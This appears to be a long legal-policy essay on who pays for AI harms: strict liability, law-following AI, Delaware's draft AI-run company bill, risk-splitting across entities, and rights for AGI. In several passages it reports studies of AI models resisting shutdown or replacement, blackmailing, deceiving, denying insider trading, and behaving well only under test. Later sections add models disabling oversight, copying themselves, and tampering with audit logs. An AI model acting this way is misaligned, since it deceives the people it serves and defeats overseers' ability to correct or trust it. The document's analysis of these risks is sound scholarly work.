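Contracts that make customers reimburse developers for damages can weaken the developers' incentive to be careful. Suppose a neighbour wins $60,000 from the developer of a bakery's van, and the developer's contract makes the bakery repay it. If the bakery can pay, it bears the cost of the developer's strict liability. The developer then has less reason to improve the software, and the bakery has no way of improving it.

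The AI LEAD Act would make such terms unenforceable if they "unreasonably" limited liability, and courts would have to decide what is reasonable. The EU directive protects victims more firmly, because a maker cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person, though businesses can still divide the cost among themselves. There is a good case for letting a large hospital accept some risk in return for a lower price, but a much weaker one for letting a bakery do so by clicking "I agree".

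### Objections to stricter liability

According to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), the AI LEAD Act and another of Hawley's bills would set American AI and the economy back. Weil replies that strict liability discourages only products whose risks exceed their benefits. But it can also discourage products that do more good than harm, because developers don't receive all the benefits. Suppose a medical model would bring $3 billion of benefits, of which its developer would keep $500 million, and would cause $600 million of harm. Society would gain $2.4 billion, but a strictly liable developer would lose $100 million and would not release it. Weil would rather subsidise useful AI than let developers avoid paying for harm. That would work if governments could identify which models to subsidise.

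Republican senators also said at Ohm's hearing that the United States must not fall behind China. Foreign developers would be liable for harm they caused in America, but Weil concedes that a victim may be unable to collect from a company with no assets there. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to name an American representative to receive legal papers, which would make it easier to sue them but not to collect damages.

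Mark Geistfeld, who leads work on AI liability for the American Law Institute, argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) that strict liability could hurt the people it is supposed to protect. He warns that even if it made AI safer, they would be worse off if the cost of insuring them against injury rose by more than the added safety was worth. This is a serious worry for customers, who would pay for a developer's insurance through higher prices, but less so for the neighbour, who buys nothing from the developer.

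Strict liability also doesn't help a victim who can't prove what caused the harm. If the ordering agents of 40 bakeries together push up the price of flour, a café may be unable to show which of them raised its costs. The European presumptions would help in some cases, and the AI LEAD Act would let courts infer a defect from the kind of accident that occurred. Mukherjee and Chang's three kinds of evidence concern fault, so a victim would still have to prove causation under the ordinary rules. Weil accepts that nobody would have a claim for some harms, such as election interference.

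Open-weight models are especially difficult. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers the model has learned, so that anyone can download, change and run it. Weil expects a company to withdraw a system after its first serious misbehaviour, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall the downloaded copies, which would go on running. He thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version of its Llama model to build a weapon. It would not be liable if publishing the model only led a rival to rush out something dangerous, and he suggests that regulators may need to deal with that directly.

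The AI LEAD Act protects developers from strict liability for harm that comes solely from a substantial modification, but only if they neither authorised the change nor could reasonably have anticipated it. A developer who publishes a model for anyone to alter may therefore get little protection. The EU directive is more lenient, exempting free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This protects volunteers who could not have paid much compensation anyway, but people harmed by their software must seek it from someone else.

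For harms too large for any firm to pay for, the main alternative to liability is regulation before release. Weil wrote his 2024 article in reply to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think liability should mostly fill gaps until regulators have set rules. He answers that nobody yet knows which rules would make very advanced AI safe, and that developers understand their systems better than officials do. But if near misses turn out to be rare, he would consider requiring a regulator's approval before release, as the United States does for new drugs. Waiting to learn how rare they are seems unwise for a model that could do $1 trillion of harm, because the damages he proposes have no effect until the firm has had an accident small enough to pay for.

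## The case for placing legal duties on AI without making it a person

Stricter liability gives companies a reason to build law-abiding AI, but the AI itself has no duty to obey the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a duty. Developers would have to build AI agents that refuse illegal orders and refuse to use illegal means to carry out legal ones. People and companies would still pay for harm the AI causes.

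The proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues mainly covers AI agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, which comes close to some definitions of AGI. They care most that these agents obey constitutional law, criminal law and basic tort law, and don't insist that they obey every law. They think the case is strongest where AI does the work of government officials, and are unsure when private businesses should have to use law-following agents.

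### Duties without rights

Most legal persons have both rights and duties, but a small child has rights and very few duties. O'Keefe and colleagues propose the reverse for AI, a status they call "legal actor". An AI agent would be a legal actor if the law treated some actions as the agent's own and imposed duties on it. It would not need any rights, such as the right to own property.

They answer the objection that AI is only a tool by imagining a knife that could detect that someone was about to commit murder with it and could retract its blade. We blame the stabber when someone is stabbed with an ordinary knife, but it would be reasonable to require this one to retract. This is a good argument for making sure that such knives retract, but a weaker one for placing the duty on the knife, because a legislature could get the same result by placing the duty on the manufacturer.

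The main historical precedent for duties without rights is slavery. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge this, reject slavery as a model, and leave open whether some AI systems might have interests that the law should protect. They also concede that once AI agents matter enough to the economy and society, people may be strongly tempted to give them rights. This will not reassure anyone who shares Hoel's worry that one right leads to another.

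### An illegal way to raise profits

Suppose a bakery owner tells an AI agent to raise profits. The only other bakery in town also uses an agent, and the two agents could agree to charge more for bread. Price-fixing is illegal, but it would bring the bakery an extra $50,000 a year. The fine would be $400,000, and the chance of getting caught is 5% a year, so the expected fine is $20,000 a year.

An agent that simply obeys its owner will do whatever he seems to want. It won't fix prices if he has made it clear that he would never break the law, but it may well do so if he has said only "raise profits".

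An agent that weighs its owner's liability will compare the $50,000 gain with the $20,000 expected liability and fix the price. It would stop if the chance of getting caught rose above 12.5%, but it could also lower that chance by deleting its messages to the other bakery. O'Keefe and colleagues call a loyal agent that breaks the law whenever this serves its owner an "AI henchman". They point out that it would be less likely than a human accomplice to betray its owner for a lighter sentence. It might also hide the crime from its owner, they add, so that the owner could honestly deny knowing about it.

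An agent that treats the law as binding rules out price-fixing without calculating the expected profit, and looks for legal options, such as wasting less flour. On these figures, obeying the law costs the owner $30,000 a year in expected profit, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues expect henchmen to sell well unless the law discourages them.

The difference between the last two agents comes from an old debate about why people obey the law. In 1897 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who cares about the law only because of what will happen to him if he breaks it. The philosopher H.L.A. Hart described people who accept a rule as a guide to their own conduct and a standard for judging other people's. They can accept a rule without thinking it morally right. O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to behave as Hart's people do, whatever is going on inside them. Such an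 agent would refuse to fix prices even if no threat of punishment could affect it.

In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt expects AI agents to cause problems for both instrumental and normative theories of law, because their abilities and incentives differ from people's. The price-fixing example illustrates the instrumental problem, since a fine that would deter most bakers might not deter an agent that is very good at calculating odds and hiding evidence.

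### How a court could find a breach and make people pay

If the bakery's agent did fix the price, customers who tried to use vicarious liability would face the obstacle that a program can't commit a legal wrong. Giving the agent legal actor status would remove that obstacle. A court could first ask whether the agent had breached its duty not to fix prices and, if it had, then ask which person or company must pay.

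O'Keefe and colleagues write that a legislature could place responsibility on those who develop, possess, deploy or use an AI agent. The rules could differ for each group. Developers might have to take reasonable care that their agents follow the law, while a business that deployed a lawless agent might be strictly liable. The agent wouldn't have to be a defendant and wouldn't pay anything.

Many offences also depend on what the offender knew or intended. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a court could treat an agent as knowing any information it received while working, and could use its instructions, training and written reasoning as evidence. They accept that the written reasoning may not be accurate. Alternatively, a legislature could write offences for AI that leave out the mental element. A court would then decide, for example, whether an agent made false statements to obtain money,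 but not whether it knew they were false.

More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at Cambridge in August 2025. According to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), they were evenly split on whether judging a human's state of mind means finding out what the person experienced or choosing the explanation that best fits the behaviour. For AI, most preferred the second, though many doubted that AI has mental states at all.

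A court could ask nearly the same question without the AI having a new legal status. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a 2025 Rhode Island bill that would make some developers strictly liable when their AI injures third parties through conduct that would count as negligence, an intentional wrong or a crime if a sane adult did it. The court would only have to compare the AI's conduct with a person's. This seems to give victims most of what legal actor status would, without a dispute about whether a program can act.

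Legal personhood might seem more necessary for AI in government. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prisoner who needs medicine every day for a month to save his eyesight. He insults a guard, and the warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue him under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably cover the damages. But an AI warden is not a "person" under that statute, the state is immune, and the medical staff were deceived, so the prisoner has nobody to sue.

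A warden built to follow the law would not forge the note. But if the design failed, the prisoner would still get nothing, because a duty on the AI doesn't remove the state's immunity. He would need a separate law that let him sue the state. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that Congress could pass such a law, allowing suits against the federal government.

### Whether anyone can build such an agent

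O'Keefe and colleagues borrow an idea from the law professor Lawrence Lessig, who argued that design can prevent conduct the law would otherwise have to punish afterwards. A speed bump, for example, slows drivers without a police officer. Companies already face a similar constraint, since American states charter them only for lawful purposes and can dissolve those that repeatedly break the law.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, objects that a trained neural network isn't code in the usual sense. Its behaviour comes from training and doesn't reduce to fixed rules, so nobody can add a line that forbids price-fixing the way a programmer can add one that stops an ordinary ordering program from spending more than $500. The developer can train the network to refuse, but can't be sure that it always will.

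This is a serious problem, but O'Keefe and colleagues mostly accept it. They expect agents to read and interpret the law rather than follow statutes translated into code, and they say that no existing method reliably makes an AI keep to any set of constraints. Hernandez Delgado replies that they therefore give no technical reason to think that aligning AI with the law is easier than aligning it with other values. That seems right. O'Keefe and colleagues have a better argument, which is that voters and legislatures have more right to choose the constraints than an AI company's staff do.

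Hernandez Delgado mainly fears "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law while somebody is testing it and breaks it later. Some experiments support at least part of this fear. In a 2023 experiment reported by BBC News, researchers had an AI bot trade shares for an imaginary investment firm. They told it that the firm was struggling, gave it a tip about an unannounced merger, and warned it that trading on the tip would be illegal. The bot made the trade and then denied having used the tip.

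Hernandez Delgado relies more on experiments that Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. The researchers gave models jobs in fictional companies and access to email, where a model might learn that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Capable models resorted to blackmail and deception without being told to, and often did so even when explicitly told not to.

Both experiments show that a model can be given a clear rule and still break it under pressure. They don't show how often agents break the law in ordinary work, because the researchers designed the situations to encourage violations, and developers have since replaced the models tested. Ignorance of the law is probably a smaller problem. Lawfare reports that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 got no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, and that the company's o3 model got several A+ grades in 2025.

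O'Keefe and colleagues want the government to deploy an agent in sensitive work only if it reaches a minimum score on a test of whether it follows the law. The test would have to be hard to fake. Hernandez Delgado proposes one that would look for agents whose obedience depends on the context, along with monitoring after release. Until such a test exists, certifying an agent as law-following could do harm because officials might watch it less closely.

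### Checking each act against the law

Another approach is to check what an agent does while it is working. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose an independent register that would link every AI system to one or more identified people or companies. Each entry would come with a machine-readable legal document stating what the system has authority to do. When the agent tried to act, software would compare the act with that document and the law then in force. Those responsible could also withdraw the agent's authority altogether.

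If the bakery's agent drafted a message to its rival proposing a higher price, the check could block the message before it went out. This would work even if the agent had no respect for the law, as long as it couldn't get round the check. The bakery would also have a record of what its agent had tried to do. The register would help with agents whose owners nobody can find.

Blycha and colleagues propose treating AI as a legal object with no duties, which could give a legislature many of the benefits of law-following AI without creating legal actors. But the checking software has to interpret the law and may get it wrong, the documents may contain drafting mistakes, and some people will run unregistered agents. Blycha and colleagues list drafting and participants outside the framework among its limits, and testing it in practice among the open questions.

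### Vague, conflicting and unjust laws

Suppose the two bakeries' agents never exchange a message, but each learns to match the other's prices. This is much less clearly illegal. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an agent in such a case could predict how a court would rule. It would have to ignore any chance of bribing the judge, hiding the evidence or persuading the president to grant a pardon. American federal judges do something similar when they apply a state's law and have to guess how that state's highest court would rule. But some legal questions, especially about what governments may do, are unlikely ever to reach a court.

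Hernandez Delgado raises a harder problem. An agent that follows the letter of the law may look for loopholes, and one that follows its spirit has to judge what the law is for, which brings back some of the arguments about values that the proposal was supposed to avoid. The text of the law still rules out many answers, and a court can settle the rest, which it can't do for a dispute about ethics. But an agent setting the price of bread has to act before any court has ruled. It could consult a human lawyer when the stakes were high, but doing so every time would make it very slow.

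A disposition to obey the law doesn't help an AI agent much when laws conflict. If one country orders a company to hand over customer data and another forbids it, the agent will break a law whatever it does, so someone has to decide in advance which law comes first.

Strict obedience can also be a problem. Lawfare notes that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws, and that automation could give rarely enforced rules an effect their authors never intended. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore let agents take some legal risks. O'Keefe had limited the idea to a defined set of laws in an earlier forum post, *Law-Following AI 1*. One reply was that an AI that follows human preferences will obey an obviously good law anyway. That reply overlooks the bakery's owner, whose preference for profit is the reason for the rule.

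Unjust laws are the most serious of these difficulties. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a would-be dictator needs the help of soldiers, police and officials, some of whom may refuse. Agents that obeyed every order would remove this protection, and agents that refused illegal orders would restore part of it, but only against a ruler who breaks the law, not one who can change it. If a legislature passed a cruel but valid statute, human officials might deliberately delay enforcing it, whereas agents built only to follow the law would carry it out. O'Keefe and colleagues say that the law need not be the only constraint on AI and that some disobedience is probably necessary for legal systems to develop, but they haven't worked out when an agent should disobey.

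### When AI helps to write the law

The proposal also assumes that people make the laws that AI obeys. Kolt warns that this may not last. AI can already draft statutes, interpret contracts and write something like a judge's opinion, and he expects AI agents to help shape the rules that govern them. An agent that would never break competition law might still help draft an exception for prices set by software. If no legislator noticed what the exception did, the agent could then fix prices legally.

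Kolt hopes people and AI can reshape the law together while preserving human control. To keep that control, legislators would at least need to know which parts of a bill an AI had drafted and for whom, and have time to read them.

O'Keefe and colleagues worry that if every AI agent followed the latest court ruling, a single judge could change the behaviour of all of them at once, and a mistaken ruling would do far more damage than it would now. They suggest giving cases that could have this effect to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country.

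### A duty whose bearer cannot pay

A legal duty on an AI agent that has no money to pay damages can still work like a safety standard, by setting out what developers should build and when courts should make people pay. But then only people are under pressure to comply, so the agent's own duty is nominal.

Some scholars at Cambridge objected that calling AI a legal actor would draw attention away from its developers. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that developers and users should themselves have to ensure that their agents follow the law. Whether this is enough depends on how a legislature drafts the statute. If it gave a delivery van a duty not to damage walls but didn't say who must pay when the van breached it, the owner of a damaged wall would be no better off.

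Other participants thought the proposal gave AI too little. They argued that a court can't fairly decide whether an agent broke the law unless the agent has some rights, such as a right to a lawyer and a right to appeal, and the workshop report supports this view, according to Lawfare. These rights seem unnecessary when only the bakery has to pay, since the bakery can hire a lawyer and raise every defence itself. They would matter more if a court could order the agent's deletion and nobody with money had a reason to oppose it.

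The law could also give an agent money without making it a person. Hernandez Delgado points out that Spanish investment funds are not legal persons, yet they hold their own assets and courts can hold them liable in their own name. British authorised unit trusts are similar investment funds. Regulators must approve both before they operate. An AI agent could have a fund of this kind, perhaps including a prepaid budget for computing power, and a court could take compensation from it. Compensation from the fund would be limited to what it contained, so a neighbour with a $60,000 conservatory to replace might get only $5,000 from it.

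## The case for AI-run entities that pay from their own assets

If an AI agent has its own money, a victim can claim against it even when nobody can find the owner, and a court can order payment without deciding whether the agent has a mind. Lawmakers have created defendants for practical reasons like these for about two thousand years. *Beyond Personhood* traces this history from ancient Rome to modern companies and trusts, and argues that legal personhood has served the needs of government rather than reflecting a capacity for moral choice.

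### Ships, slaves and electronic persons

Leibo and colleagues take ships as a precedent. A ship can do enormous damage, and its owner may live abroad or hide behind shell companies. Maritime law therefore lets a court arrest the ship and hear the claim against the ship itself. If the owner doesn't come forward to defend it and pay, the court can sell the ship or its cargo and give the claimant the proceeds. Leibo and colleagues would let courts treat an AI agent without a traceable owner in much the same way, by seizing its working capital or "arresting" its software. They see personhood as a set of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, so an AI could face penalties without having the right to vote.

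A program is harder to arrest than a ship, which is in one place and usually has a resale value. If a court seized one copy of an agent, other copies might still be running abroad, and the seized copy might have no resale value. The victim therefore needs the agent to have money in an account that a court can reach.

Roman law had such a fund, called the *peculium*. A slave could not own property, but his master could let him run a business with the fund, which legally remained the master's. People who did business with the slave could sue the master, generally for no more than the fund contained plus whatever the master had gained from the deal. In effect, the master had limited liability for a business run by someone the law treated as a thing. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo has suggested a "digital peculium" for robots.

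The Roman rule protected masters less than this comparison suggests, because it limited only debts to people who had chosen to deal with the slave. If the slave injured someone, the master had to pay in full or hand the slave over to the victim. A faithful modern version would protect the bakery against a mill that sold flour on credit to the bakery's agent, since the mill could have asked how much money the agent had, but not against the neighbour, who never agreed to deal with the van.

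The European Parliament suggested something similar in February 2017, in a resolution that proposed "electronic persons" and raised the possibility of compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a register linking each robot to its fund. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against electronic personhood in 2018, and the Commission did not take up the idea. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the Commission called electronic personhood unnecessary, because existing people and companies could be held responsible for the harm. Like Bryson, the group also warned that victims could recover no more than the electronic person's own assets. In October 2020 the Parliament itself declared that AI systems did not need legal personality.

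### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI would run. They designed it to identify both the human behind an act and the AI that carried it out.

Software has no body, so it is hard to say which AI did something. An agent that makes 17 copies of itself might count as one agent or as 18, and its developer might update it until nothing of the original is left. Arbel and colleagues think the law should separate one AI from another according to their goals. They imagine twins, Anna and Betty, and a legal system that blames Anna whenever either of them does wrong. If Betty doesn't care about her sister, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law has to tell them apart. But if each twin is content as long as one of them prospers, Anna may confess to Betty's crimes or hide money with her, so the law has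 to treat them as one.

Arbel and colleagues cite some evidence that AI models differ in this respect. In tests by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of the first 100 trials. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt stated that no other copy of them existed, which might mean that shutdown matters less to them when a copy survives. This is weak evidence, because small changes in wording can alter a model's behaviour for many reasons.

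An A-corp would avoid the counting problem by making the company the defendant. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Its owners would have to disclose their identities, and a sale of the A-corp would take effect only once it was publicly recorded, as with land. The owner would give a secure digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other agents. The bakery's manager could, for example, let a purchasing agent spend $500 a week on flour. If an impostor ordered $20,000 of flour in the bakery's name, the mill would see no valid certificate, and the order would not bind the bakery.

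The certificate would lead back to the human owners, who could be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. To identify the AI, Arbel and colleagues rely on incentives. An agent needs money and computing power for almost any goal, and the A-corp would hold both. A manager that gave broad permissions to agents with different goals would risk losing both, so it would have a reason to screen and audit its agents. A-corps that did this badly would eventually run out of money. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents with consistent goals, so an award of damages would affect whichever AI systems were in charge. Someone harmed could then sue the A-corp without knowing which AI was responsible, just as a customer can already sue an ordinary company without knowing which employee made the mistake.

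Certificates work better for contracts than for accidents. The mill can refuse an order that comes without one, but a van can hit a wall without anyone having checked for a certificate, and an agent that broke into a computer would be unlikely to show one. Investigators might still trace the agent if its A-corp had rented the servers. The argument from survival is also rather optimistic, because badly run human companies can last for years, and an A-corp that hid the harm it did would keep more of its money than one that paid for it.

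The law professor Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms, mainly because he thinks they would be most useful to criminals. He also worries that they would move to whichever country regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues answer that governments could make A-corps a condition of access to American markets and computing power. This requirement would cover most commercial agents, but probably not one running a downloaded model on its owner's machines.

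### What Delaware's draft would do

Delaware may be the first place to try something similar. It has nearly 2.3 million registered businesses, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) reported that a subcommittee began work on a test programme after the legislature passed a resolution. The resulting draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), is dated 2 June 2026, but nobody had introduced it by 19 November. Because the bill imposes a tax, three-fifths of the members of each house would have to vote for it.

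The draft would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, with a single owner, called the member, and an AI agent as its manager. In principle the member can be a person or a Delaware business, but only businesses can apply to the test programme, and one AIC cannot own another. If the member dies, dissolves or goes bankrupt and nobody replaces it, the AIC must close and pay its debts from its own assets.

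The member must put in enough cash, or investments that can be quickly turned into cash, to make the AIC "adequately capitalized". The Secretary of State would set a minimum, and the AIC must hold at least that much in cash or such investments. Its total assets must exceed its liabilities, including possible ones, by more than the minimum. It must also be able to pay its debts on time and have enough capital for its kind of business.

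Suppose the minimum is $50,000, and the bakery puts its van into an AIC that holds $55,000. The van then destroys the neighbour's $60,000 conservatory. The AIC now needs more than $110,000 to be adequately capitalized. The draft requires the AIC's member, here the bakery, to keep it adequately capitalized, and lets creditors enforce that duty. Read literally, this would make the bakery put in over $55,000 more, and the neighbour would get all her money. But the draft also states that an AIC's debts are solely its own, and the bill's sponsors describe the member as shielded from those debts. A court might therefore decide that the duty to add capital doesn't extend to paying for accidents. The legislature ought to settle this before passing the bill, because it determines how far members are protected from an AIC's debts.

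The shield does not protect a member that used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of the law, which includes conduct the member should have known was of a prohibited kind. Nor does it protect a member that knowingly or carelessly let the AIC operate outside its stated purpose. The member also remains liable for its own conduct under other laws, so the neighbour could still sue the bakery for choosing a van known to overlook low walls. But if the AIC was adequately capitalized at the time of the accident, she could not hold the bakery liable solely because the AIC was its instrument or agent. The draft would therefore remove one of the main ways the law now attributes a machine's acts to its user.

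The draft would make intent easier to prove through a presumption that an AI agent knows whatever it can derive from its abilities and training, and that it intends the consequences an ordinarily prudent person would foresee. Ayres and Balkin propose a similar presumption, but under the draft the AIC would pay from its own assets.

The manager must keep a signed log of every action it takes. The business behind the test must keep its records for at least two years after the test ends and show them to officials on request, but records that officials obtain would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a law firm's review of the proposal, mentions recent reports of agents manipulating audit logs and asks how officials could trust evidence that the agent might influence. One answer would be to have separate software keep the log so that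 the agent could not alter it.

AICs would operate only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which officials can waive some of the usual rules. A committee with ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of Delaware's Supreme Court or their stand-ins, would decide which businesses to admit. The Chief Justice's role is odd because the court might later hear appeals about the same companies. The committee could exempt participants from particular state laws, but not from criminal or consumer protection laws. Officials could suspend a trial immediately, and every applicant would have to show that it could shut its agent down.

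The programme would start within six months of the bill becoming law and run for 30 months. Each test could last up to 24 months, and the act would expire after 36 months unless the legislature extended it.

Most of the safeguards protect people who do business with an AIC. It must tell them beforehand that they are dealing with a temporary test, that Delaware doesn't endorse it and that its owner has a liability shield. The committee must also check that the applicant's plan protects them if the test fails. The applicant has to describe the risks to everyone else, but the draft doesn't tell the committee to check that the plan protects people like the neighbour, who would never see a disclosure.

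### The dispute over the shield

The draft's public advocates are Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay, who runs Norm Ai, a company that sells AI for legal work. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), they argue that AI agents can already do business by themselves and will move offshore, beyond the reach of any court, if they have no legal status in America. Giving an agent a legal identity would give people an entity to sue and make the agent's conduct easier to trace.

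Nay argued in a 2023 essay that the law of several states doesn't clearly stop an AI from running an ordinary company with no human in charge. If he is right, an AIC would be more closely supervised than the existing alternative, an ordinary Delaware limited liability company, which needs no minimum capital and no log of its manager's every action. This is the best argument for the draft. But the AIC is optional, and a business that wanted less scrutiny could still use an ordinary company. To make the AIC's safeguards apply widely, Delaware would also have to restrict AI management of ordinary companies.

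Critics mostly object to the limit on liability. Christopher Bruner, a business law professor at the University of Georgia, said in WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* that there was "no overarching regulatory plan" for dealing with the harm such companies could cause, and that nobody yet knew how risky a business the sandbox would admit. David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania called the proposal "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about outsourcing liability. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, expects an "overly generous liability shield" without a well-developed reason for it, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*.

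Patibanda-Sanchez replies that the aim is to define where liability falls, not to shield anyone from it. The draft does both, since it makes the AIC liable and protects the member from liability. Bruner's complaint is partly unfair, because the draft gives officials considerable power to refuse or stop a test. But stopping a test doesn't compensate anyone for damage that has already happened.

Fasken raises much the same objection as Bryson and Harari, that an AIC would have no human manager who could lose a job or reputation or go to prison. The AIC's member would have some of these worries, but a large company might not worry much about losing $50,000 on one test.

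Representative James Comer, who chairs the US House's main investigative committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, on 26 October 2026. He feared that the AIC could "protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless harmful actions". He asked for all the administration's documents on the policy by 9 November, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). Meyer noted that the letter had arrived just before an election and said he would wait for "the political winds" to die down. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency* suggests that Congress may be considering limits on what states can do.

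Delaware also has a financial interest. Fasken reports that company fees and taxes bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, while Texas and Nevada are trying to draw companies away. Frank Burns, a Democratic state representative, sees the shield as a way to raise more of this money and expects it to "encourage riskier models to be used". Delaware may also have a good reason for the shield, but it would collect the fees while victims elsewhere could bear much of the harm.

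### How one owner could divide the risk

Burns's prediction about riskier models depends on whether owners and developers would still pay for safety. Zucca addresses that question in the paper whose abstract Legal Theory Blog published in November 2026. He treats legal personhood for AI as a combination of separate assets and limited liability. Splitting a business among many such entities leaves too little money to compensate victims fully and gives the owner less reason to take care.

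Some invented figures show how. Suppose the bakery has grown into a delivery company with 40 driverless vans and $2 million, or $50,000 per van. Each van has a 1% chance a year of hitting a gas pipe and doing $1 million of damage, so the expected harm is $10,000 per van. A sensor that would prevent these accidents costs $6,000 a year per van, which makes it well worth having. But the owner will buy it only if it costs less than the damages the business expects to pay:

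| How the owner arranges the vans | Paid to the victim of one accident | Expected payment per van each year | Worth buying the sensor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company with 40 vans | $1,000,000 | About $10,000 | Yes |
| Ten entities with four vans each | $200,000 | About $2,000 | No |
| Forty entities with one van each | $50,000 | $500 | No |

With 40 entities, the owner saves $240,000 a year on sensors and expects to pay $20,000 in damages. Victims bear the other $380,000 of expected harm. Requiring the owner to put several vans in each entity would not help much, as Zucca also finds, because an entity would need about 13 vans before the sensor was worth buying.

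Splitting makes no difference when an entity can pay for all the harm it causes. The neighbour would get $5,000 for her wall under any of these arrangements. Splitting is a problem only for large losses, but those are the losses people can least afford to bear themselves.

Delaware's draft has no rule that combines the liabilities of one owner's AICs. Forty AICs would owe $40,000 a year in tax, much less than the sensors would cost. The committee could refuse to admit so many, and the duty to add capital would defeat the scheme if courts enforced it literally, but an owner would still have good reason to try it.

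### One fault in every van

Zucca also worries that every entity running on the same model could share a defect. How serious this problem is depends on what the developer has to pay. Suppose 1,000 vans use the same driving software, and each belongs to a separate entity with $50,000. Every year there is a 1 in 250 chance that a faulty update makes all of them crash on the same day, at a cost of $1 million each. The total harm would be $1 billion, and the entities could pay $50 million of it.

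The software's developer could prevent the fault by spending $3 million a year on testing. The expected harm is $4 million a year, so the tests are worth doing. But the entities expect to pay only $200,000 a year between them, so their owners have little reason to pay more for safer software. The developer will run the tests only if it expects to bear most of the loss itself, and Zucca thinks developers now bear only a small fraction of the harm their defects cause.

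Zucca compares the developer to a bank that makes loans and sells them to investors. The bank has less reason to check its borrowers once other people bear the losses, so regulators generally require it to keep at least 5% of the risk. In this comparison, the people the AI might harm are like the investors, except that they never chose the risk and cannot put a price on it.

The developer would skip the tests if it had to pay only 5% of the $950 million that the entities can't pay, because its expected loss would be just $190,000 a year. It would run them if it had to pay the full $950 million, which would raise its expected loss to $3.8 million a year. Zucca concludes that the developer should bear nearly all of the loss that the entities can't pay. If nobody can observe how careful the developer is, it should bear the full harm, presumably because customers then can't reward it for safety.

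Requiring the developer to hold more capital may not solve the problem either. European insurers must hold enough to survive all but the worst one year in 200 (the 99.5% standard). The faulty update is rarer than that, so under a similar rule the developer would need the same capital whether or not it ran the tests, and the rule would give it no reason to run them.

### Capital, insurance and liability beyond the entity

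A minimum capital rule could prevent splitting if the minimum were high enough, but that would be expensive. To cover one $1 million accident per van, the delivery company would have to set aside $40 million, although its vans cause only $400,000 of damage in an average year. A minimum of $50,000 per entity would cost much less but would leave most of a large loss unpaid.

Compulsory insurance is a better way to cover ordinary accidents. An insurer with many customers could cover each van for somewhat more than $10,000 a year and charge much less for vans with the sensor, which would give the owner a reason to buy it. The entity's size would no longer matter. Delaware's draft allows insurance but does not require it. Fasken asks whether insurance should be required, and whether a parent company should have to guarantee an AIC's debts. Insurance would work less well for the faulty update,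 because an insurer that covered all 1,000 vans would face a $1 billion bill and would probably cap or exclude that risk.

Zucca recommends another remedy, which is to combine the liabilities of entities under common control. The 40 entities would again have $2 million between them, and the owner would again buy the sensors. Owners might try to avoid the rule by putting entities in friends' names, so it would depend on accurate ownership records like those Arbel and colleagues want. The rule would not help much if vans belonging to hundreds of owners shared a fault.

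For that, liability has to reach the developer, the only party in the example able to prevent the fault. Zucca would make developers liable for harm caused by defects in their models and require them to hold capital to pay for it. He would judge capital rules by whether they encourage care as well as whether they keep firms solvent. His proposal has the same difficulties as strict liability generally, the first being that a developer may be unable to pay $950 million.

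Together, insurance, combined liability and developer liability would make AI-run entities much safer for the people around them. They would also remove most of the benefit an owner gets from the liability shield. The main benefits left would be a registered name, a log, and an official with the power to stop the agent. A legislature could require all three for ordinary companies that use AI agents, without further limiting anyone's liability.

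## The case for giving AGI rights so that it can be held liable

An AI-run company still belongs to its human owners. Salib and Goldstein would go further and let an AGI itself own money, make contracts and sue. They expect that holding humans accountable will fail once AI works without oversight, so they think the law will have to deal with AI directly. They want the law to penalise AI that misbehaves, but argue that the rights have to come first because a penalty can't deter an AI that has nothing to lose.

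Their 2026 *Virginia Law Review* article is mainly about preventing a violent conflict between people and AI. Compensation for accidents is a side issue.

### Why each side would attack

Salib and Goldstein consider an AI that is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals people don't want. It can predict what people will do and plan accordingly. It is moderately powerful, so people can't be sure of controlling it and it can't be sure of defeating them.

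Under current law, such an AI is its developer's property. A developer will want to replace an AI that shares 40% of the developer's goals with one that shares 80%. The AI can't pursue its own goals once the developer shuts it down or retrains it, so it has a strong reason to resist. In experiments that Salib and Goldstein cite, researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that models with different goals would replace them. Some of the models slipped mistakes into their answers, tried to disable oversight, or tried to copy themselves to another server.

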